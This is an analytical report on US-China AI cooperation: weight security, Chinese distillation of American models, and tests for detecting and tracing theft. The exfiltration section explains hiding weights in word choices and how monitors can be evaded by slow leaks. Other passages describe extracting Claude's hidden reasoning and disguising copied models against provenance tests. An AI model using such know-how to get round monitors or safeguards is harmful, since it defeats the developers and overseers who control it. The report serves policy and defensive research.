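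China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a legal blog, finds several gaps in the renewed agreement. The agreement does not protect private companies or require either side to report patents from joint work. The English version makes cooperation subject to each country's laws and "regulations", but the Chinese version uses a word for lower-ranking rules, which might let officials restore the old ownership terms by issuing a minor rule. The post calls the agreement a "narrow and weak bridge", though better than none.

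An exchange about AI risks would produce test results and procedures rather than patents, so ownership would matter less. The absence of companies would be a bigger problem, because they know far more than governments about frontier models. An official delegation would have to get its information from the companies, which would be reluctant to share anything a competitor could use.

### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

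The two governments' clearest shared interest is keeping powerful models away from everyone else. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would work out best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that he also considered it vital for the United States to stay ahead of China. He evidently saw no conflict between the two aims. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* points out that American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the top models, so the two governments could do a great deal without waiting for anyone else.

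A terrorist group might misuse a model that a company offers to the public, or it might steal the weights. Most proposals deal with misuse. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* recommends common rules on what models should refuse to do, so that criminals can't switch to the more permissive country's products. The two governments would also set up an emergency hotline and share examples of suspicious requests. Sharing examples such as questions about how to poison people would reveal very little to a rival about how to build a model.

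Cooperation against theft by third parties would deal more closely with the companies' secrets, but some of it looks feasible. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for securing model weights, joint research on encrypting them, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a company's defenses are adequate without seeing the weights. Countries already develop cryptographic standards together while keeping their own systems secret. The partners would have to keep to general standards, because sharing details could expose weaknesses in existing defenses.

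Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, goes further, proposing that researchers from both countries study how to identify leaked models and evaluate the security of the systems that run them. He says none of this requires trust. That is easier to accept for research on test systems than for work on a real company's defenses, because evaluating those defenses means looking for ways in, and a foreign intelligence service would want the results.

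The United States and China could probably agree on a security standard like RAND's SL3 more easily than on anything stronger. Each government would like its rival's model weights to be safe from criminals, which is the aim of SL3, but its spies may not want them to be safe from state operations, which is the aim of SL4. RAND has already published its recommendations for SL3, so the American side would give away little by discussing them. The leading American companies would gain little, since they are already roughly at SL3, and they would remain exposed to Chinese intelligence. The main benefit would come from raising the standard at weaker companies in both countries.

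China has a reason to care how well American companies protect their model weights, even while its own companies publish theirs. Criminals who stole a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos could use it against Chinese banks and hospitals as easily as American ones. China may also soon have more weights of its own to guard. MacCarthy reports that the closed models China is considering would be available only to approved users, partly because its leaders fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks.

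For now, though, a criminal who wants a good model can download one legally. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) considers open-weight models an unusually promising subject for the two governments to cooperate on. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the governments should study how to keep safeguards in place after someone downloads and alters a model, a problem nobody has solved. But they warn against pressing China to stop releasing weights, which Beijing would take as an attempt to hold its companies back. The Trump administration itself encourages American companies to publish open models.

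Neither government is likely to give up the dangerous uses of AI that it wants to deny to others. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* mentions, for example, finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks and using persuasive AI to recruit spies. An agreement aimed at private groups avoids this problem only if those groups are separate from the state. The hackers FireEye tracked in China included contractors and criminals as well as soldiers. A government that uses such people for its own operations may not want to help a rival catch them.

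## How much has been taken, and how much it has helped Chinese developers

The value of a no-theft promise depends on how much Chinese developers gain from American models. If copying accounts for half a year of their progress, Washington has good reason to want the promise and Beijing to break it. If it accounts for only a few weeks, neither should concede much for an agreement. There is little public evidence on the theft of model weights, slightly more on algorithmic secrets and plenty on distillation, though most of the numbers come from a single American company.

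### Weights

The main American accusations of 2026 concern answers that Chinese developers collected from models running on American servers, not the theft of a frontier model's weights. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*, an Italian news report on the largest of these campaigns, notes that Alibaba got none of Claude's weights, source code or training data. It also mentions that the White House suspected China of having gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Such access would not necessarily include the model's weights, and Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempt to distill Mythos.

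The distillers' behavior suggests that they do not have Claude's weights. A company with the weights could produce as many answers as its chips allowed, including the model's private reasoning, and wouldn't need thousands of false accounts to buy them. An intelligence service might still have stolen a model and kept it to itself. State intrusions often stay secret, so the lack of an accusation is weak evidence that no such theft has succeeded.

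### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of know-how is by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, though part of the verdict against him no longer stands. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential files, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, which dealt with chips and supercomputer design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors pointed to plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform for Chinese use.

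On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions. That offense requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. Chhabria wrote that no trial evidence tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government or indicated that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria found the evidence insufficient even though Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent program.

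The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Ding must also pay a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the amount as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

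A promise between governments would have covered this theft only if Beijing had supported it, and prosecutors could not even prove that Ding meant to help Beijing. The files described machines more than training methods, and the convictions do not show that the files improved any Chinese model. A later case is still open against the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI accuses of hiding a recorder in a meeting room.

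### The counts of distillation

Suspicions of distillation predate the published counts. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

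*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of Chinese campaigns in February 2026. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Anthropic's counts are far larger. Anthropic gave US senators its figures on Alibaba in a letter (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*) dated June 10 (The News, *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy*).

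The federal agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Two days later Anthropic published its longest account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) and the American broadcaster VOA report OpenAI's accusations but give no total.

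| Date | Accuser | Accused | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Chinese developers | No count reported |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, in its letter to senators | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts |
| September 8, 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | "Billions of tokens" in "millions" of exchanges |
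| September 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi | About 190 million exchanges |
| By early December 2026 | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot | No count reported |

An exchange is roughly one request and the model's reply. News reports often round Anthropic's September total up to 200 million. That total combines periods of very different lengths, so a daily average gives a better comparison. The averages here assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

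| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cannot be added together because their periods overlap. The June letter covered April 22 to June 5, and the September report covered May to July. If the June total was spread evenly, about 23 million of its exchanges fell in May and early June. That leaves about 128 million for the following eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba sped up after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba. *China's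 Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October study from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, uses a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. That is roughly the sum of the February and June figures and leaves out the much larger ones from September.

### What the counts measure

Many of these exchanges were not used as training examples for a Chinese model. Anthropic observed three million exchanges from Z.ai over ten days in June, and Z.ai used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build its research software. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude to answer, though it also saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

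On the other hand, Anthropic can count only what it detects, and other people's conversations with Claude look like ordinary use even if a developer later obtains the records. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such records from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to save what the customers typed and received.

Anthropic says some developers obtained Claude's full reasoning, which ordinary customers can't read. Claude returns this reasoning only as a "signature", a reference that Anthropic's system can look up in later requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Anthropic says another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most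 failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If Anthropic's account is right, it strengthens the company's trade-secret claim.

Moonshot gave customers Claude's answers when they thought they were using its Kimi model, and DeepSeek did the same to some of its customers. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, submitted data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau used DeepSeek, which passed their requests to Claude. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, put this leak of Chinese users' data in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The leaks give Beijing its own reason to restrain the practice. They also make it less likely that the state planned these campaigns,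 since a security ministry would hardly have sent police and military data to an American company.

### What the accusers have shown

In February Anthropic explained some of how it had identified the companies. It used account records to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and the records also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

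Anthropic has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check the counts or the names. Its September report lists the web domains and a network address behind a dating-app fraud so that other companies can look for them, but it lists no domains or addresses for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic has a reason to keep its detection methods from people trying to evade them. Its accusations are also not purely marketing, since its new measures against distillation may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

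The best evidence from outside the American companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, published in The Straits Times in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to produce answers and computer code, companies selling software that automates the work, and specialists preparing the material to train smaller Chinese models. Beijing encourages the practice because it makes AI cheaper for factories. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) found similar descriptions in Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. This evidence establishes that distillation from American models is common in China, but most of it concerns small specialized models. It does not confirm Anthropic's claims about Alibaba's or Moonshot's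 best models.

### Mistakes in the joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Anthropic, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Their lists of copied models contain errors that make this harder to accept. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, a date that The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepSeek Is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* (2025) recorded the next day. Most of the 12 did not yet exist:

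| American model on the DeepSeek list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The last three models came out too late even for the period the agencies give. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of GPT-4o were available in time for the original R1.

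The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and it released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.2, but not to the original R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025 and which many people still cite as proof of what Chinese developers can do.

The Moonshot list has other oddities. It includes Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana as separate entries, though they are the same Google model, and it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, whose servers would have recorded this, described campaigns against its Opus models two days later, but named Fable as a target only in the case of Z.ai, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards. The agencies may know something that Anthropic chose not to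 publish, but their descriptions of the DeepSeek and Moonshot campaigns cite no accounts, logs or intercepted messages.

Anthropic and Reuters have evidence of their own, so none of this casts doubt on the campaigns. But the agencies infer the importance of distillation from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, and the number of requests can't show how much the rest of a developer's work contributed.

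### How many months copying is worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

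The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how large the gap between American and Chinese developers would be without distillation. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which describes the calculation, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated, from the few published experiments, that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

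A sixteenfold American advantage is four doublings. If every doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that distillation wins back equal two doublings, so distillation would help Chinese developers as much as having four times their present computing power.

In one of the experiments that IFP used, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times. By that standard, 190 million exchanges is an enormous amount, though the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February is less than a fifth of what the experiment used. But DeepSeek was training a weak model on the complete reasoning of a stronger model that it owned. A developer whose model is already nearly as good as Claude, and who sees only part of Claude's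 reasoning, should gain much less from each example.

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. The difference covers everything they gain from following a few months behind, not only from theft. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Chinese developers read American research, learn which ideas are worth trying, and buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of their original price. Most of this is legal, and a promise not to steal would not affect it.

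The author's own adjustments would raise the figure. The author thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than Epoch's estimate of seven, because American companies keep their best models to themselves for a while, and that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. The total would then be somewhat more than 15.5 months.

IFP's numbers fit the observed gap well, since 13 months minus 6.5 is close to Epoch's seven. But they leave no room for the other ways of following or for Chinese developers' own efficiency. If those narrow the gap by two or three months, distillation must narrow it by less than 6.5, or the chip advantage must widen it by more than 13. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

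Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. This may not be independent confirmation, because Khan co-wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an IFP report published in August, and may have used the same calculation.

The history of the gap is evidence against distillation being the main cause of Chinese progress. SCSP does not estimate the gap in months, but it read approximate scores off Epoch's chart, which combines more than 50 tests. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 appeared in January 2025, and 9 points behind in November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted, and the gap grew in a year when, according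 to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling heavily. However, earlier distillation may have escaped notice, and a comparison made on the day of a major Chinese release makes the gap look smaller. SCSP itself warns that such scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese research from those of distillation.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* goes further, arguing from the same kind of data that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that a cycle of distillation and release must explain it. But developers who waited for an American model and then worked out for themselves how to match it would also stay a few months behind. Academics have done this without access to a rival's outputs. A small team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes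 of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

Distillation may matter more now than in 2024. American developers use more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. This training is expensive because most of a model's attempts at a task teach it little, whereas a developer that distills another model gets successful attempts without having to produce the failed ones.

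The AI blogger Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from a frontier model are an excellent way to start training a model to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Lambert, at Interconnects, looked at what the three developers in Anthropic's February report had used Claude for and called the impact "very mixed". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to think it can do without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One Chinese outlet reported that he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let a company get ahead. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

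### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This could be true even if Moonshot also distilled. A better architecture lets a model learn more from the same data and computing power, while distillation supplies better data. Outside researchers could test how much the architecture helps by training two small models on identical data, one with the new architecture and one with the old. To tell how much, if at all, Claude's answers improved K3, they would need to know what Moonshot trained it on.

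Z.ai makes a similar claim for GLM-5.4, which it released on November 23. The model has 750 billion parameters, or weights, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If outside tests confirm this, Chinese developers can still make progress while American companies restrict access to their models' answers.

### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation much harder in the second half of 2026. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. If distillation were unimportant, these measures should have had little effect on Chinese developers.

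Safeguards against distillation have slowed two Chinese developers, according to unnamed Reuters sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and one source blamed the safeguards in part. Another source said they had also slowed Moonshot.

A US rule that took effect on November 19 makes the test harder to interpret, because it could also slow Chinese developers. It requires licenses for overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the rule and the safeguards against distillation affect different stages of development. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, needs a huge amount of computing power, so the rule should mainly delay new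 flagship models. Distilled answers are more useful in post-training, which refines a model afterward, so the safeguards should soon slow the smaller updates released between flagships.

The dates help to separate the effects of the safeguards and the chip rule on Z.ai. The company had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source said the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards can therefore explain at most the earlier delay of about a month, from November to the end of the year, and any delay beyond that would be due to the chip rule. The chip rule is unlikely to have caused much of the earlier delay, because data centers already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission. But GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of GLM-5.4, and big projects often run late for ordinary reasons.

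Moonshot's case is weaker evidence about distillation, because the company's forecast of slower releases is about chips. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and the source expects K4 around the middle of 2027. The company expects the usual gap of six months between major releases to grow to 12 or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power. Nobody has said how much of Moonshot's delay comes from the safeguards alone.

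A delay of a month or so is much less than 6.5 months, but it doesn't refute IFP's estimate, because Z.ai and Moonshot still have the data they collected earlier, and the effect of losing fresh data should grow as American models improve. The safeguards also leave useful data exposed. ChinaTalk points out that when Claude writes software on a customer's computer, the customer sees every file it edits and every test it runs. A distiller can keep the attempts that pass their tests and train on them without seeing the reasoning. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, so the safeguards have made the best models harder to distill but haven't stopped distillation.

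Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, from three to six, but that estimate included the effects of both the safeguards and the chip limits. On the index it used, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in the firm's method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat. If GLM-5.5 is released before the February deadline for data centers, its performance will be a better test of how much Z.ai depended on Claude.

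## Whether a broken promise could be detected and traced

A government deciding whether to keep a no-theft promise will weight every penalty by p, the chance that the victim detects and traces a theft. The victim might notice the theft itself, or later recognize the stolen secrets in a rival's product. Either is enough to raise suspicion, but not to show that a government was responsible.

### Watching for weights on their way out

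A company can limit the data leaving its servers but can't block all of it, because customers have to receive their answers. A thief who controlled a server could hide the model's weights in those answers. For example, where "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, the thief's software could write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice could then read one digit of the file from a sentence that looks normal to the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

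Their check works because an honest server chooses between the two words by a repeatable procedure. The model gives each possible word a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers computed from a starting number, the seed. The same model, question and seed should therefore produce the same word again, so the company can repeat its customers' questions on a second, isolated server and compare the answers. Honest servers occasionally produce different words because chips round their arithmetic slightly differently, which can change the result when the choice is close. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely such rounding is to explain each mismatch, and flag those it cannot plausibly explain.

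On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. The paper estimates that someone who could have smuggled out a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. Chinese models trail American ones by about that long on average, so the finished copy might be little better than what Chinese developers had built themselves by then. It is less clear how often the check wrongly flags harmless output, because the paper's summary puts the rate below 1% but its list of results gives 0.01%.

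False alarms were a serious problem when other researchers tried the check over longer periods. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ran it on streams of 250 answers and raised an alarm at the first word it classed as dangerous. This rule raised alarms on 98 to 100% of the harmless streams, but on none of the streams with the simpler of two kinds of leak. The test was harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time.

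Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that adds up weak evidence from many answers. The chance that it will ever raise a false alarm is below 1%, provided that normal traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up. It caught the simpler leak on all four test models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who also knew the seed could leak more slowly and avoid detection on some models. Such a leak might be too slow to steal a large model in useful time, but it could still transmit a small secret such as a training method.

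Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both studies, so at least one leading developer has taken an interest in the problem. But repeating customers' questions would not expose a thief who copied a backup or bribed an engineer with legitimate access.

### Comparing two models' weights

If a company misses the copying, it may still recognize its model later with a provenance test, which checks whether one model derives from another. The most reliable kind compares the models' weights. Weights are random numbers when training starts, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that look for traces of the same random start in two models.

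Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Two models trained separately are therefore unlikely to have similar units in the same order, while a model that is copied and trained further normally keeps every unit in its place. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the models almost certainly share an origin, because even with only ten units, chance would produce that order about once in 3.6 million tries.

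Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

A thief could defeat the simple version by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that pairs the units twice, using two measurements of their activity, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. When Zhu and colleagues retrained one layer of a copy from scratch, the second version still detected the copy.

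Later weight tests have done just as well on small collections of public models. The test in *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) made no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, and needed less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarity scores of at least 0.97 between a model and its fine-tuned versions and at most 0.23 between unrelated models, but covers only 29 pairs.

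In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) tried to hide a copied model by adding random noise to part of its weights. Their test still gave a clear match even when the noise had reduced the model to little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam. They acknowledge that the test might miss some cleverer disguises.

A match between two sets of weights does not show which model was copied from the other, since both might derive from a third. This uncertainty would matter less if the original were a closed American model, because a Chinese developer would have no lawful way to get its weights. But the tests need both sets of weights. If China requires its most capable models to stay closed, as MacCarthy expects, investigators will have only the suspect model's answers.

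### Recognizing a model by its answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another by comparing only their answers. They send the suspect model and its supposed parent the same short, random prompts and count how often the next token is identical. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. They then count how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. If it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, they conclude that it derives from the parent.

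In a trial on more than 600 small public models, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of its accusations were correct. Asking more questions uncovered more derived models but also caused more false accusations, because the test picked up similarities that had other causes. The choice of control models mattered even more. When Nikolić and colleagues drew only four controls at random from a varied collection, fewer than one accusation in ten was correct.

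Another approach is to look for shared mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer, one that an unrelated model seldom gives. A suspect model that makes the same mistakes is probably related to the original. On 770 pairs of models, this test identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the test by Nikolić and colleagues identified only 19.4%. Much of the difference came from the format of the questions. When all the models received plain text, the best of the older tests identified 81.6%.

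Neither study dealt with a developer trying to avoid detection. A company that guessed the test questions could train its model to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on their scores alone.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a thousand models

Suppose American investigators apply a test with Stemma's error rates to 1,000 Chinese models, looking for copies of one American model. If five of the 1,000 are copies, the test will flag 0.878 × 5, or about 4.4 of them, on average. It will also flag 0.01 × 995, or about ten models that have nothing to do with the American one. More than two-thirds of the accusations would be false. The result depends heavily on how many copies there are:

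| Copies among the 1,000 models | Copies flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 8% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 31% |
| 50 | 43.9 | 9.5 | 82% |
| 500 | 439 | 5 | 99% |

The last row also describes a single model that investigators already considered as likely as not to be a copy, perhaps because they had caught someone copying the file. An answer-based test is therefore much better at confirming a suspicion than at finding suspects. A stricter threshold would help, but nobody knows how strict it would have to be. The Stemma experiment had 672 unrelated pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean less than one false alarm, too few to measure. Weight comparisons have much less trouble here because they produce such small probabilities of a chance match that testing a thousand models makes no practical difference.

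False accusations also weaken the promise itself, because a government that expects blame anyway has less reason to keep it.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A well-known accusation based on a provenance test involved two Chinese companies, Huawei and Alibaba. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model that it said it had developed itself. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had taken Alibaba's smaller open model Qwen2.5-14B, enlarged it and trained it further.

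The researchers examined the four tables of weights in each layer that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. They calculated each table's standard deviation, which measures how widely its weights are spread, and tracked it from the first layer to the last, producing four curves per model. They then measured how closely two models' curves rose and fell together, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

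Huawei's laboratory denied the next day that it had built Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also found a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice does little to settle whether Huawei copied the model, because a company can use another model's code without copying its weights.

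There were good reasons to question the test. Each curve has only one point per layer, and any two curves that rise steadily toward the last layer will match fairly well, even if the models are unrelated. Yoon and colleagues compared only a dozen models and reported no false-alarm rate. Models within Alibaba's own Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training might account for part of a high score. The main author's identity was also unclear, and someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, according to The Decoder. But anyone could repeat the measurement, since both companies had published their models' weights.

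The method has since identified 99.2% of related models, with a 1% false-alarm rate, on a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used to compare weight tests. That makes the Pangu result harder to dismiss, though a good average doesn't prove any one case. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". A dispute between two governments would be harder to settle if the weights were secret.

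### Why secret use escapes every test

A provenance test needs either the suspect model's weights or its answers. An intelligence service that used a stolen model on an isolated network to look for flaws in foreign software would publish neither. Lohn thinks China's motive for this kind of theft is growing. Unless the American company noticed the copying, the US government would have to learn of it from a spy, an intercepted message or a careless operator.

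A thief could also use a stolen model to write training examples for a public model trained from scratch, which would contain none of the stolen weights. Zhu and colleagues would count the public model as independent, because they define independence by a model's random starting weights, not by its training data.

An answer-based test might still detect a resemblance. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a student built on Meta's Llama that became more similar to its teacher after distillation, by 0.10 on a similarity scale, although the two shared no weights. But the student would show the same kind of resemblance if its developer had bought the answers from the teacher's owner, so the test could not distinguish state theft from a customer's breach of contract.

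### Why stolen methods are so hard to prove

Theft of algorithmic secrets leaves even less evidence to examine. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, method and data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They tested the models at four stages of training and found no relation between them at any stage. Someone who stole a complete training recipe and followed it exactly could therefore produce a model that passes as independent.

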